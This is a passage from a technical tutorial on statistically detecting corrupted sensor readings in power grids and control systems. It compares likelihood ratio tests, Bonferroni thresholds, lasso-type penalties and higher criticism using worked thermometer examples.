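A defender who has listed the possible break-ins can test only the sets of components that those break-ins could corrupt, because the derivation does not require the test to consider every set of k components.

A comparison from control engineering shows why this helps. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Detection of Attacks in Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Anguluri, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2020) compares two ways to detect attacks on a large system made of subsystems. A central detector applies one chi-square test to all the measurements, while a decentralized scheme tests each subsystem separately and raises an alarm if any of the chi-square tests does. The central detector uses more information about the system, and its measurements capture at least as much of the attack, but either scheme can perform better. Adding sensors or lengthening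 the record increases the degrees of freedom, which may not improve detection.

For example, take ten subsystems with ten degrees of freedom each. An attack on one of them leaves a squared residual of 20 times the noise variance, all of which appears in that subsystem's own test. At an overall false-alarm probability of 5%, the central test detects the attack about 38% of the time and the separate tests about 67%. If the attacker spreads the same total evenly over all ten subsystems, the central test's detection rate stays at about 38%, but that of the separate tests falls to about 18%. Splitting up the test therefore helps if attacks stay within the groups the defender chose.

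Excluding the break-in on the logging server, the single break-ins in the previous section's table give 13 candidate sets of corrupted thermometers: each thermometer alone, and the groups behind vendor B, vendor A and the gateway. An attacker who takes over vendor A's update service might alter only two of its four thermometers. The fit that allows corruption in all four still covers this case, because the corruption it estimates for the other two can be zero.

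Larger sets produce larger drops by chance, so each set needs its own limit, based on a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the set has members. Allowing each set a false-alarm probability of 0.05/13 gives a limit of 8.36 for a single thermometer. The drop of 9.80 exceeds this limit, so the test raises an alarm. A test of every possible set of six would not raise one, because T₆ is 15.52 and its safe limit is 16.92. Both tests cover any single break-in except one at the server. The test that uses the list is more sensitive to those break-ins, but it has no guarantee against combinations that the defender left off the list.

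### Setting the threshold

If nothing is corrupted, the drop for a set of k components chosen in advance follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. The largest of many such drops has no simple distribution. The sets share components, and all the residuals depend on the same fitted state, so the drops are correlated in a way that depends on H. However, the true state has no effect on them, so the defender can simulate the test under no attack without knowing the state:

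1. Draw a vector of noise from the assumed distribution.
2. Multiply it by P and compute T_k, searching over all the sets just as the real test does.
3. Repeat many times and take the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

Anguluri applies this procedure to a fault at an unknown time and checks it with 4,000 fault-free trials at each of many starting states. The starting state's effect on the readings ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 times the noise level, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%. A test that wrongly assumed a starting state of zero raised a false alarm in nearly every trial once that effect exceeded about five times the noise level.

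The alternative used above, dividing the false-alarm probability by the number of candidate sets, is the *Bonferroni correction*. It keeps the overall false-alarm probability within the chosen limit because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. This holds even if the events are not independent, and the correction needs no simulation. But the more the candidates overlap, the further the threshold is above the level needed, and the more attacks the test misses. Anguluri's example has 99 possible fault times, and neighbouring times predict almost the same readings. The simulated threshold is about 9.4, while a Bonferroni threshold for 99 candidates would be 12.1.

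*Max-Rank* (2023) reports the same pattern in simulations of up to 20 tests. With five tests and an overall error rate of 5%, Bonferroni limits each test's error rate to 1%, however strongly the tests are correlated. The paper's method calibrates on the rank order of recorded data, so it can relax the per-test limits as the correlation grows and still keep the overall rate at 5%.

The acceptable false-alarm probability depends on how often the test runs. At 5%, a test that runs once a minute would raise about 72 false alarms a day. To limit this to one a year, the defender needs a probability of about two in a million, which takes roughly a hundred million runs to estimate by simulation. The Bonferroni correction avoids the simulation with one line of arithmetic, which for ten thermometers puts the limit on the largest normalised residual at 5.2.

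With a fixed threshold, the probability of a false alarm can increase with the number of measurements. Kekatos and Giannakis set the limit on the normalised residual to 3.0 in their simulations. That limit gives a false-alarm probability of 2.7% for ten thermometers, but the probability could be as high as 12% for the 46 measurements in their smaller grid.

### When the noise level is wrong or unknown

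All of these thresholds assume that σ is correct. If the thermometers' noise has a standard deviation of 1.3 degrees instead of 1, the false-alarm probability of the k = 1 test rises from 5% to about 27%, and that of the chi-square test to about 35%. With more sensors, a smaller error in σ raises the false-alarm probability as much. *Attack Detectors for Data Aggregation in Clustered Sensor Networks* (López-Valcarce and Romero, 2015) simulates 128 sensors that all measure the same value. One of its detectors sums the squared deviations within each cluster of sensors. When the operator underestimates the noise variance by one decibel, or about 20%, the detector's false-alarm probability rises from 5% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the number of clusters.

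The defender can instead estimate the noise from the readings, as long as the attack limit leaves enough uncorrupted components. When thermometer ten is tested, the other nine readings have a standard deviation of 0.86 degrees, which puts thermometer ten 3.62 standard errors from their mean. Because an estimate from nine readings is uncertain, the alarm threshold must come from Student's t distribution with eight degrees of freedom. With the Bonferroni correction for ten candidates, the threshold is 3.83, so there is no alarm. The evidence against thermometer ten therefore depends partly on knowing that the noise is 1 degree.

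The test's result depends on which readings go into the noise estimate. *Statistically Significant Linear Regression Coefficients Solely Driven By Outliers In Finite-sample Inference* (2025) gives this same limit, but for residuals divided by a noise estimate that includes the suspect. With ten thermometers, that ratio can't exceed 3, however far off the suspect is, so it could never reach 3.83.

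Two corrupted components can hide each other in the same way. Suppose two thermometers both read 100 degrees too high and the defender tests for one corruption. When the defender leaves out the first, the second is still among the remaining nine and inflates the noise estimate. The ratio is about 2.5, below the limit, and making both readings higher doesn't change it. A test with a known σ would raise an alarm. Setting k too low is therefore much more dangerous when the noise level is estimated from the same readings.

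*Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* (2019) describes Rosner's method, which avoids this problem. The method removes the most extreme reading, recalculates the mean and noise, and repeats this until it has removed s readings, where s is the assumed maximum. It then checks the removals in reverse order. In the example with s = 2, the first removal looks unremarkable, but the second thermometer is then far outside the other eight, so the method classifies both as outliers.

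Some tests fail even against a single corrupted sensor. López-Valcarce and Romero examine the F-test, which compares the differences between cluster averages with the variation inside clusters. One enormous false reading raises both, and if the clusters are the same size, their ratio tends to 1. That is below any practical threshold, so an attacker can shift the overall average as far as they like with little risk of detection. In their simulations, Bartlett's test, which checks whether all clusters have the same variance, worked better when the noise level was unknown. It did worse with two or four clusters than with eight, because five corrupted sensors could reach every cluster and raise all the variances by similar amounts, whereas with eight clusters at least three stay clean.

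If the noise is correlated and the defender knows its covariance matrix, a linear transformation of the readings makes the noise independent with equal variance, and the same derivation applies. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2016) uses this step for grid meters. The transformation may spread one meter's corruption over several transformed readings, so the defender must still search over sets of original meters.

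Correlation over time is easier to overlook. Suppose a defender averages 100 successive residuals before testing them, and neighbouring noise values have a correlation of 0.8. If the noise is autoregressive, meaning that each value is a fixed fraction of the last plus something new, the average has about three times the standard deviation it would have with independent noise. A threshold meant to give 5% false alarms would give about 50%. Tang and colleagues model each meter's noise as autoregressive and derive a GLRT for it. In simulations on a standard 30-bus grid, their detector outperformed the one that assumes independent noise.

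If the noise isn't Gaussian, fitting the corruption by least squares still gives a usable statistic, but the chi-square limits no longer hold. Occasional large errors are the main problem. If the thermometers' noise followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of 1 degree, the k = 1 test would have a false-alarm probability of roughly 14%. Step 1 of the simulation can draw from the correct distribution if the defender knows it, or from residuals recorded while the components were clean. An attacker already present then will have raised the threshold.

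### A comparison on a power grid

Kosut and co-authors, whose theorem on hidden attacks appeared in the previous section, also studied the GLRT as a detector. They simulated the IEEE 14-bus network, a standard test grid, with 54 measurements and an attacker who controls two meters. With only one attacked meter, the GLRT and the largest-normalised-residual test coincide, so a useful comparison needs at least two.

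Their version differs from the one above only by adding a Gaussian prior on x, with covariance Σ, to represent what a grid's operator usually knows about its likely state. The GLRT then penalises unlikely states as well as large residuals. Kekatos and Giannakis note that if the units make the noise variance 1, the only change is that P becomes I − H(HᵀH + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹Hᵀ. Pa is then no longer zero for any nonzero a = Hc, so a large attack of this kind can become detectable, as a later section explains.

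The study plotted detection probability against false-alarm probability for the GLRT, the chi-square test and the largest-normalised-residual test, and the GLRT performed best. This fits the reasoning above, because the chi-square test allows for corruption of all 54 measurements and the residual test for corruption of only one. But the size of the attack matched the size assumed in the GLRT, so the result applies to a defender who has chosen k well.

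The GLRT is also asymptotically optimal with a suitable threshold. If the same attack continues over many independent snapshots of the grid, the probability of missing it shrinks exponentially, and no other test makes it shrink at a faster rate. This result applies to long records and doesn't establish that the GLRT is the best test for one snapshot of 54 readings.

### The cost of the search

The 54 measurements contain 1,431 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. There are 24,804 sets of three and 3,162,510 sets of five. One search over sets of five is feasible, but calibrating the threshold with 10,000 simulated runs would take more than 30 billion fits. With 500 meters, there are about 255 billion sets of five, and even a single search becomes impractical. Kekatos and Giannakis note that the general problem is NP-hard and consider it intractable even for moderately sized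 grids with few bad readings.

Sometimes the structure of the problem removes the need for a search. If all components measure the same number, the k readings to leave out are always the highest few, the lowest few, or some from each end. After sorting the thermometer readings, a defender with k = 2 only has to check three pairs: the two highest, the two lowest, and the highest with the lowest.

The usual shortcut in power systems is to test one meter at a time. If the largest normalised residual exceeds the limit, the operator removes that meter, fits the state again, and repeats until no residual exceeds the limit. Kekatos and Giannakis tested this on the 14-bus network. They multiplied two of the measurements by 1.2 and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The corruption raised the error of the estimated state from 0.028 to 0.143. Removing meters one at a time reduced it to 0.040, close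 to the 0.034 of an estimator given the list of measurements to ignore.

The shortcut can also remove the wrong component. Suppose seven thermometers read 20 degrees, two corrupted ones read 23, and an honest one reads 17.5 because of unusually large noise. The mean is 20.35, so the thermometer reading 17.5 has the largest residual. Its normalised residual is 3.00, above the limit of 2.81, so the defender removes it. The two corrupted thermometers then have normalised residuals of 2.47, and the procedure stops with both still in use. A search over pairs finds the two corrupted thermometers, because leaving them out reduces the squared residual by 17.6, compared with 15.2 for leaving out the one reading 17.5 and one corrupted one.

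Kekatos and Giannakis therefore replace the limit on the number of corruptions with the lasso penalty. This turns the search over sets into a single convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve quickly even for large grids.

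## Sparsity penalties as detectors

The defender can replace the attack limit with a price. The fit may then use any number of corruptions, but each one adds a fixed charge c to the quantity that the fit minimises:

½‖z − Hx − a‖² + c × (number of nonzero entries of a)

A component is worth including only if it reduces half the squared residual by more than c. For the thermometers, a penalty of c = 3.94 corresponds to the earlier threshold of 7.88 on the drop in squared residual. Leaving out thermometer ten gives a drop of 9.80, which exceeds the threshold. Leaving out thermometer five as well adds only 1.9, which does not. The defender therefore identifies one corrupted thermometer without fixing k in advance. Finding the best set still requires a search, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a component becomes nonzero, leaving no slope for an algorithm to follow.

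The lasso charges for the size of each corruption instead:

½‖z − Hx − a‖² + h × Σ wᵢ|aᵢ|

Here h is the penalty weight, and wᵢ = √Pᵢᵢ adjusts for how much of a corruption in component i appears in the residuals. The penalty does not apply to the state x, because the defender has no reason to expect a room temperature near zero.

This function is convex, so any minimum an algorithm reaches is global. The absolute value also has a corner at zero, which makes many of the estimated corruptions exactly zero. A penalty on aᵢ² has no corner, so a small step away from zero would add almost nothing to the penalty, and every thermometer would end up with a small estimated corruption.

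### When the lasso returns zero

For any given a, the best-fitting state leaves the residual r − Pa. Since Pr = r, expanding the square gives

½‖r − Pa‖² = ½‖r‖² − aᵀr + ½‖Pa‖²

Choosing a instead of zero therefore changes the lasso's total by

−aᵀr + ½‖Pa‖² + h Σ wᵢ|aᵢ|

Only the first term can be negative, and it can lower the total by at most Σ|aᵢ||rᵢ|. If |rᵢ| ≤ hwᵢ for every component, the penalty is at least that large, so no pattern of corruption does better than a = 0. If |rᵢ| > hwᵢ for some component, a small corruption there lowers the total, because the term ½‖Pa‖² shrinks with the square of the corruption and soon becomes negligible. So the lasso returns zero exactly when

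|rᵢ| / √Pᵢᵢ ≤ h for every component i

The left-hand side is the normalised residual multiplied by σ. The lasso therefore returns a nonzero corruption exactly when the GLRT with k = 1 raises an alarm at the threshold h²/σ², so the penalty weight sets the alarm threshold. Anguluri credits this observation to Fuchs, who made it for known signal patterns in Gaussian noise in *The Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test and the Sparse Representations Approach* (2010). Anguluri extends it to systems with an unknown starting state.

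With h = 2.81, the lasso raises an alarm on the ten thermometers because thermometer ten's normalised residual, 3.13, exceeds h. A defender who only wants the decision can get the same answer from one pass over the residuals, without solving the lasso.

Penalty weights chosen for other purposes can give far too many false alarms. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) considers h = σ√(2 log n) for n data points, a classical choice for estimation. For ten thermometers, this weight is 2.15σ and the false-alarm probability is about 28%. The probability falls slowly as n grows, and is still about 18% for 1,000 components with nearly independent residuals. The weight should instead be chosen to give an acceptable false-alarm probability, using simulation or the Bonferroni correction as in the previous section.

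If the defender instead uses the penalty h‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of the whole corruption vector, the same algebra gives a corruption estimate of zero exactly when ‖r‖ ≤ h, which is when the chi-square test raises no alarm. *Thresholding tests* (Sardy, Giacobino and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2017) proves the corresponding result for Fisher's F-test, the standard test of whether a group of regression coefficients is zero. It cites earlier work showing that the lasso's test is powerful when few coefficients are nonzero and powerless when many small ones are, and that the reverse is true of the F-test.

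Their remedy is to divide each test's statistic by its own threshold and compare the larger result with a new threshold. A simple, conservative version gives each test half of the 5% false-alarm rate. This raises the limit on the thermometers' normalised residuals from 2.81 to 3.02, and thermometer ten's residual still exceeds it.

### Shrinkage and refitting

The lasso raises the right alarm on the thermometers but badly underestimates the corruption. When only thermometer ten has a nonzero estimate, setting the derivative to zero gives

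0.9 × a₁₀ = 2.97 − 2.81 × √0.9

so a₁₀ is 0.34 degrees. Thermometer ten actually reads 3.3 degrees above the average of the other nine. The lasso subtracts 2.96 degrees from that difference, and it would subtract the same amount from a difference of 10 or 100 degrees. This is called *shrinkage*, and it happens because the penalty keeps charging for every extra degree of corruption after the component has been selected.

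Shrinkage also affects the estimated temperature. The lasso removes only a tenth of the suspicious difference, so its estimate is 20.30 degrees, barely below the plain mean of 20.33. She and Owen show that the lasso's estimate of the state matches Huber's classical estimate, which limits the influence of any single reading. For the thermometers, one false reading can move the estimate at most 0.3 degrees from the mean of the other nine, however large the corruption.

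The usual remedy is to use the lasso only to select components and then *refit*. The defender keeps the selected set, drops the penalty and fits by ordinary least squares. For the thermometers, this gives a corruption of 3.3 degrees and a temperature of 20.0.

A refitted estimate can instead be too large. The lasso selects a single thermometer only if it differs from the average of the others by more than 2.96 degrees, so the refitted corruption always exceeds 2.96 degrees, even when the alarm is false. An operator shouldn't treat the size of a refitted corruption as further evidence that the attack is real.

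### When the noise level is unknown

The penalty weight h = 2.81σ depends on the noise level. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010), in *Square-Root Lasso*, removed this dependence by not squaring the error:

‖z − Hx − a‖ + λ × Σ wᵢ|aᵢ|

If all the readings and corruptions double, both terms double, so the same λ works at any noise level. The slope of ‖r − Pa‖ at a = 0 is −r/‖r‖, and repeating the earlier argument shows that the square-root lasso returns zero exactly when

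|rᵢ| / (√Pᵢᵢ ‖r‖) ≤ λ for every component i

Anguluri proves that this is the GLRT for a single fault when the noise level is unknown. For thermometer ten, the ratio is 3.13/3.97 = 0.79. This is below 0.80, the Bonferroni limit for a 5% false-alarm probability, so there is no alarm. The decision is the same as that of Student's t test in the previous section, written as a penalty.

The square-root lasso has the same weakness. In the earlier example of two thermometers that both read 100 degrees too high, each has a ratio of only 0.67, so the method detects no corruption.

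Belloni and colleagues prove that the square-root lasso is nearly as accurate as a lasso with a known noise level, even under some non-Gaussian noise. That guarantee concerns the accuracy of the estimates, whereas the limit of 0.80 assumes Gaussian noise.

### A brief fault at an unknown time

Anguluri applies these tests to a system that receives one brief impulse through one of its inputs, as when an actuator misfires once. The sensors all work correctly, but the operator doesn't know when the impulse came, which input it came through, or what state the system started in.

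Each combination of time and input channel has a *signature*, which is the sequence of outputs that an impulse of size one at that time and on that channel would produce. The lasso has one coefficient for each signature instead of one for each sensor, and the unknown starting state replaces the room temperature. A nonzero coefficient gives a time and a channel.

An unknown starting state can hide much of a fault. If someone measures the water level in a sealed tank 100 times, and someone adds a bucket of water after the sixth reading, the last 94 readings are higher than the first six. But an operator who doesn't know the original level can explain most of that with a higher starting level. The visible fraction of the squared size of the fault's signature equals the share of readings taken before the fault, which is 6% here. The fault must therefore be about 4.1 times as large to be as detectable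 as it would be with a known starting level. If the water is added after 51 readings, the factor is 1.4.

A fault with a high visible fraction can still be hard to detect. Water added after 94 of the 100 readings has a visible fraction of 94%, but only six readings show the change. For a fixed amount of water added after t readings, the visible squared size is proportional to t(100 − t)/100, which is largest at t = 50 and equal for t = 6 and t = 94.

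In systems where disturbances fade, the starting state soon has little effect on the readings. If 90% of a disturbance remains from one reading to the next, only the first ten possible fault times have a visible fraction below 90%, and a longer record doesn't increase that number. For the tank, the number grows from 89 with 100 readings to 359 with 400.

The threshold depends only on how the visible parts of the signatures correlate with one another, so the operator can compute it by simulation before any data arrive. For the tank, the Bonferroni threshold from the previous section gave a false alarm rate of 1.4% instead of the intended 5%. On a second system, the simulated threshold for unknown noise kept the rate between 4.8% and 5.3%, even though the noise was three times the usual level and the starting state varied widely.

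That second system consists of two masses joined by springs, with noisy measurements of both positions. Anguluri gave the first mass an impulse whose signature had a total length of five times the noise level, and repeated this 3,000 times for each fault time. For a fault at step 55 of 200:

| Result | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| The test detected a fault | 95% |
| It detected a fault and gave the time to within one step | 85% |
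| It detected a fault and named the correct mass | 72% |

An impulse on one mass soon moves the other, so the two signatures are similar, with a correlation of 0.95 after removing the effect of the starting state. As a result, many faults are attributed to the wrong mass. In a rough calculation that assumes the fault time is known, the correct signature has an expected score of about 5 and the wrong one about 4.75, and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.32. The correct signature therefore scores higher about 79% of the time. In the simulation, 76% of detected faults were attributed to the correct mass. Doubling the impulse would raise the calculated figure to about 94%.

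The study covers only one impulse on one input. It leaves simultaneous faults on several channels, lasting faults and sensor faults to future work, although Anguluri notes that steps, ramps and sensor faults would change only the signatures.

### Several corruptions

With more than one corruption, the lasso is no longer equivalent to the GLRT for k components. Whether it returns zero still depends on each residual separately, so its alarm is always the k = 1 test, however many components it selects afterwards. In the thermometer example, this lowers the detection rate only slightly. If two thermometers read 3 degrees too high, the lasso raises an alarm about 67% of the time, compared with a little over 70% for the k = 2 test.

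The disadvantage can be much larger when some components influence the fit more than others. Suppose ten sensors measure one temperature, and all read zero at a reference level. Eight ordinary sensors change by 1 unit per degree and two sensitive ones by 10. All have noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The temperature is at the reference level, and an attacker adds 20 units to each sensitive sensor's reading, which imitates a rise of 2 degrees.

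Without noise, least squares estimates a rise of 1.92 degrees, because the sensitive sensors dominate the fit. The largest normalised residual is 1.93, so a lasso with h = 2.81 flags no sensors. However, leaving out both sensitive sensors reduces the squared residual by 30.8, far above the limit of 13.60 for k = 2. The chi-square test, with a limit of 16.92, would also raise an alarm.

If the attacker adds 40 units instead, the lasso does raise an alarm, but it selects the wrong sensors. It estimates a corruption of −1.1 units in each of the eight ordinary sensors and none in the two sensitive ones. The readings fit two explanations exactly: either two sensors are 40 units too high, or the temperature rose by 4 degrees and eight sensors are 4 units too low. The first needs fewer corruptions, but the second has a smaller total, 32 units instead of 80. The weights wᵢ reduce this difference,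 but the second total is still smaller. The failure comes entirely from replacing the number of corruptions with a sum of their sizes. A search over sets could identify up to four corruptions, because any one of these ten sensors determines the temperature alone.

Whether the lasso can select the right set depends on H. Let S be the truly corrupted set, s the signs of its corruptions, and W_S the diagonal matrix of its weights. Without noise, the lasso selects no honest component if, for every component j outside S,

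|P_jS (P_SS)⁻¹ W_S s| ≤ wⱼ

The left-hand side measures how much the shrinkage of the real corruptions affects the residual of component j. When k of the ten thermometers are corrupted and all read too high, the condition becomes k/(10 − k) ≤ 1. The lasso can therefore separate up to four corrupted thermometers from the honest ones, which is the most that any method can guarantee to identify. For the two sensitive sensors, the left-hand side is about 1.8 times the right, so the condition fails.

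The corruptions must also be large enough that the lasso doesn't shrink their estimates to zero. If four thermometers read too high by the same amount, that error must exceed 4.4 degrees before the lasso selects them, compared with 2.96 degrees for one thermometer.

She and Owen found the same failure on a standard artificial dataset with 75 points. Points 1 to 10 are the real outliers. Points 11 to 14 are valid but lie far from the rest, so they strongly influence the fit. The lasso selected points 11 to 14 and none of the real outliers, and no penalty weight could correct the error. She and Owen report that the lasso "hardly works for any benchmark dataset" in outlier research. Those datasets are designed to be difficult, but an attacker who can choose which sensors to corrupt can create the same difficulty.

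Their alternative starts from an algorithm for solving the lasso. The algorithm fits the state, computes the residuals, and reduces the size of each residual by hwᵢ, or sets it to zero if its size is smaller than hwᵢ. It takes the reduced residuals as its new estimate of the corruption, subtracts them from the readings, and fits the state again, repeating until the estimates settle.

She and Owen keep each residual above the limit at its full size and set only those below it to zero. This one change, called *hard thresholding*, removes the shrinkage. On the artificial dataset, it selected exactly the ten real outliers and estimated their corruptions at between 9.7 and 10.8, where the true size was 10.

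However, the problem is no longer convex, so the result can depend on where the algorithm starts. In the example with 40 extra units, hard thresholding again selects the eight ordinary sensors if it starts from ordinary least squares. If the defender first converts every reading to degrees and starts from the median, hard thresholding selects the two sensitive sensors. In general, She and Owen recommend starting from a fit that outliers can't easily distort.

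### Corruption that lasts

An attacker who controls a sensor may corrupt it for hours. The ordinary lasso penalizes each false reading separately, without using the fact that they all came from one sensor. The *group lasso* collects all the corruptions of one component over a period into a vector aᵢ and penalizes its Euclidean length, ‖aᵢ‖. The estimated corruption of a component is then either zero for the whole period or can be nonzero at every time in it.

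For example, suppose that each thermometer takes 20 readings while the room temperature varies freely, and thermometer ten reads 1 degree too high the whole time. With an overall false-alarm probability of about 5% and a known noise level, the chances of an alarm are:

| Test | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary lasso on all 200 readings | About 11% |
| Chi-square test on all 200 readings | About 24% |
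| Group lasso with one group per thermometer | About 40% |
| Average each thermometer's residuals, then apply the lasso | Over 90% |

The group lasso does better than the first two because it assumes that the corruption stays in only a few thermometers. It still allows any pattern over time, which lets in more noise. Averaging works best here because it looks for a constant error, but an attacker can defeat it by alternating the sign of the error.

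*Localization and Estimation of Unknown Forced Inputs* (Anguluri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) uses a group lasso to find the source of forced oscillations in a power grid. Faulty or compromised equipment can cause these oscillations, which may lead to blackouts. Disconnecting the source is a cheap remedy, but putting a sensor on every possible source would be expensive, so the operator must infer the source from measurements elsewhere. The method penalises each source's inputs over the whole record as one group and leaves the unknown starting state unpenalised.

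With high probability, the method is guaranteed to flag no inactive source if the response to each one differs enough from the responses to the active sources and the starting state. If every active source is also strong enough, the method flags all of them. The required strength rises when sources have similar effects. The guarantee also requires a stable system in which no combination of a starting state and active inputs leaves the outputs at zero.

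The last few inputs in a record may be impossible to recover because their effects haven't reached the sensors yet. The lasso then has infinitely many solutions, but under the same conditions none of them includes an inactive source. The paper also recommends refitting by least squares, which removes the part of the error bound due to the penalty.

All of this requires the operator to know the system's equations. *Sparse Actuator Attack Detection and Identification* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses recorded inputs and outputs. It identifies attacked actuators by convex optimisation, whether the attack multiplies a command by some factor or adds to it.

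### Separating shared patterns from false ones

An unobservable attack leaves a residual of zero in every test on a single snapshot, so a penalty on the residuals can't detect it. Measurements over time may still reveal the attack if the true states normally move together and the false ones don't.

*Identification of Successive "Unobservable" Cyber Data Attacks in Power Systems* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied this with phasor measurement units, which took 30 readings a second on each channel. The readings form a matrix M with one row per time and one column per channel. Twenty seconds of data from six units in central New York gave 600 rows and 23 columns. Four shared patterns account for more than 99.99% of the matrix's total squared size, even though a disturbance occurred during that time. A matrix made up of a few such patterns has *low rank*.

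The method splits the readings into three parts:

M = L + CWᵀ + N

L holds the honest readings, N is noise, and C holds the false changes to the grid's state, with one column per state variable. The known matrix W converts those changes into readings, so every row of CWᵀ is an unobservable attack. The method minimises

‖L‖\* + λ × (sum of the lengths of C's columns)

while keeping the unexplained part within the noise. The first term, the *nuclear norm*, is the sum of L's singular values, which measure the strength of its patterns. It replaces the number of patterns in the same way that the lasso's sum replaces the number of corruptions. The second term is a group penalty that favours false changes in few state variables.

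Gao and colleagues prove that, without noise, the method can find exactly the affected channels and raises no alarm when there is no attack. The proof requires that the attacker falsifies few state variables, that these variables affect the measurements in sufficiently different ways, and that λ lies in a suitable range. It also assumes that the attacker falsifies the same variables throughout, and that the false changes don't follow the patterns of the honest data. They justify this last assumption by supposing that the attacker doesn't fully know how the grid behaves over time.

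In the example of the village that draws 5 MW, that assumption can determine whether the method detects an attack. An attacker adds 3 MW to the village's three meters. If the grid is steady during the record and the attack began before it, the added 3 MW is constant, like most of the correct readings, and the method can mistake it for part of L. If the attack begins halfway through the record, no other readings in the grid show the same step, so the method can detect it.

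But a factory starting up in the village would produce the same step in the same three meters, so the method would treat a real change as false. The method works only where the physics links the state variables closely enough that a change in only one of them is implausible.

Detecting an attacker who switches meters at every time step requires a different penalty. Earlier work, which Gao and colleagues cite, splits the data into a low-rank matrix and a matrix with scattered nonzero entries, and penalizes the absolute value of each entry in the second. Gao and colleagues also describe a version with both penalties, for attackers who control some components throughout and alter others only briefly. That version requires choosing two penalty weights, and their proof covers only the version with one.

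## Detecting an unknown number of corruptions, at once or over time

The generalised likelihood ratio test needs an attack limit, and the lasso raises its alarm exactly when the test for one corruption does. Some defenders can't justify any limit. For example, an operator who buys temperature readings from 10,000 privately owned thermometers doesn't know who updates them or which of them share a network, so one, forty or a thousand of the thermometers may be giving false readings.

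To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the operator knows the true temperature at each thermometer and all the corrupted thermometers read too high by the same amount. An uncorrupted thermometer's reading differs from the truth only by independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The *strength* of a corruption is the amount it adds to the reading, divided by that standard deviation.

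### Three ways to combine many readings

The *maximum test* uses only the largest deviation. For 10,000 thermometers, a limit of 4.56 degrees gives a false-alarm probability of 5%. This test suits a few strong corruptions, while the chi-square test suits many weak ones, which raise the total squared deviation even if none stands out.

*Higher criticism* covers the cases in between. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, introduced it for problems of this kind. It starts from the p-value of each component, which is the chance that an honest component would deviate at least as far as this one did. If nothing is corrupted, about 1% of the p-values fall below 0.01, about 2% below 0.02, and so on. Higher criticism measures the largest excess of small p-values over those expected shares. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest,

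HC = the maximum over i ≤ n/2 of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

The numerator is the difference between the share of p-values no larger than p₍ᵢ₎ and the share expected by chance. The denominator is the typical random variation in that share, so each score is roughly a number of standard deviations.

For the ten thermometers in one room, the p-values come from the normalised residuals:

| Rank i | Thermometer | p-value | i/n | Score |
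|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0017 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.107 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.234 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.278 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.307 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The statistic is 7.5. For ten independent components, a limit of about 4.7 gives a 5% false alarm rate, so thermometer ten alone is enough to trigger the alarm.

Now suppose that ten other instruments give p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and six above 0.3. The maximum test needs one p-value below about 0.005, so it raises no alarm. The first four scores of higher criticism are 2.9, 4.1, 5.0 and 5.8, and the fourth exceeds the limit. No single instrument is very suspicious, but we would expect fewer than one of the ten p-values to be 0.04 or less. (The chi-square test also raises an alarm here. With only ten components, higher criticism has little room to beat both of the other tests.)

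The limit of 4.7 is also about right for 10,000 independent components. Of the 5% false alarm rate, the smallest p-value alone causes about four percentage points, whatever the number of components. In theory, the limit for n components grows like √(2 log log n), with natural logarithms here and below. For 10,000 components that formula gives 2.1, and at that limit the smallest p-value alone would cause a false alarm about 15% of the time. The defender should therefore find the limit by simulation.

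With all three tests set to 5% false alarms, their approximate detection rates on 10,000 thermometers are:

| Corruption | Maximum | Chi-square | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thermometer, strength 6 | 93% | 8% | 92% |
| 40 thermometers, strength 2.5 | 57% | 54% | 75% |
| 1,000 thermometers, strength 0.7 | 10% | 96% | 20–25% |

In the middle row, about five honest thermometers deviate by more than 3.5 degrees by chance, and about six corrupted ones also deviate that much. Eleven such deviations are suspicious even if none reaches 4.56. In the last row, higher criticism does badly because the small excess is spread over the whole range of p-values. To cover all three rows, a defender can pair higher criticism with the chi-square test, as Sardy and colleagues did with the lasso and the F-test.

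### The detection boundary

How strong must corruptions be before any test can detect them? The standard answer lets the number of components n grow, while a fraction n^(−b) of them have corruptions of strength √(2r log n). A larger b means fewer corruptions, and a larger r means stronger ones. Detection is possible when r exceeds

- b − 1/2, if b is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − b))², if b is between 3/4 and 1

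*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits this *detection boundary* to Ingster and, independently, to Jin. As n grows, the best test's error probabilities shrink to zero above the boundary, while every test becomes no better than guessing below it. Higher criticism reaches the same boundary without knowing b or r, so a defender who can't justify a particular value of k loses nothing by using it in this limit.

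Both formulas come from counting. About n^(1−q) honest components exceed the level √(2q log n), and this count varies randomly by about its square root. Of the n^(1−b) corrupted components, about n^(1 − b − (√q − √r)²) exceed the same level. They show up if they outnumber the random variation, which requires

1 − b − (√q − √r)² > (1 − q)/2

The best level to check is √q = 2√r, twice the strength of the corruptions. Substituting this into the inequality gives r > b − 1/2. But almost no honest component exceeds the level q = 1, so a higher level only misses more corrupted components. Once r passes 1/4, the best level therefore stays at q = 1, and the inequality becomes the second formula.

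The maximum test always uses the level q = 1, so its boundary is (1 − √(1 − b))² for every b. This is the best possible boundary when b is at least 3/4, but not when b is smaller.

With n = 10,000 and b = 0.6, the corrupted fraction is 10,000^(−0.6), or 0.4%, which is about 40 thermometers. The boundary is r = 0.1, a strength of √(2 × 0.1 × 9.21) = 1.36. The maximum test's boundary is r = 0.135, a strength of 1.58.

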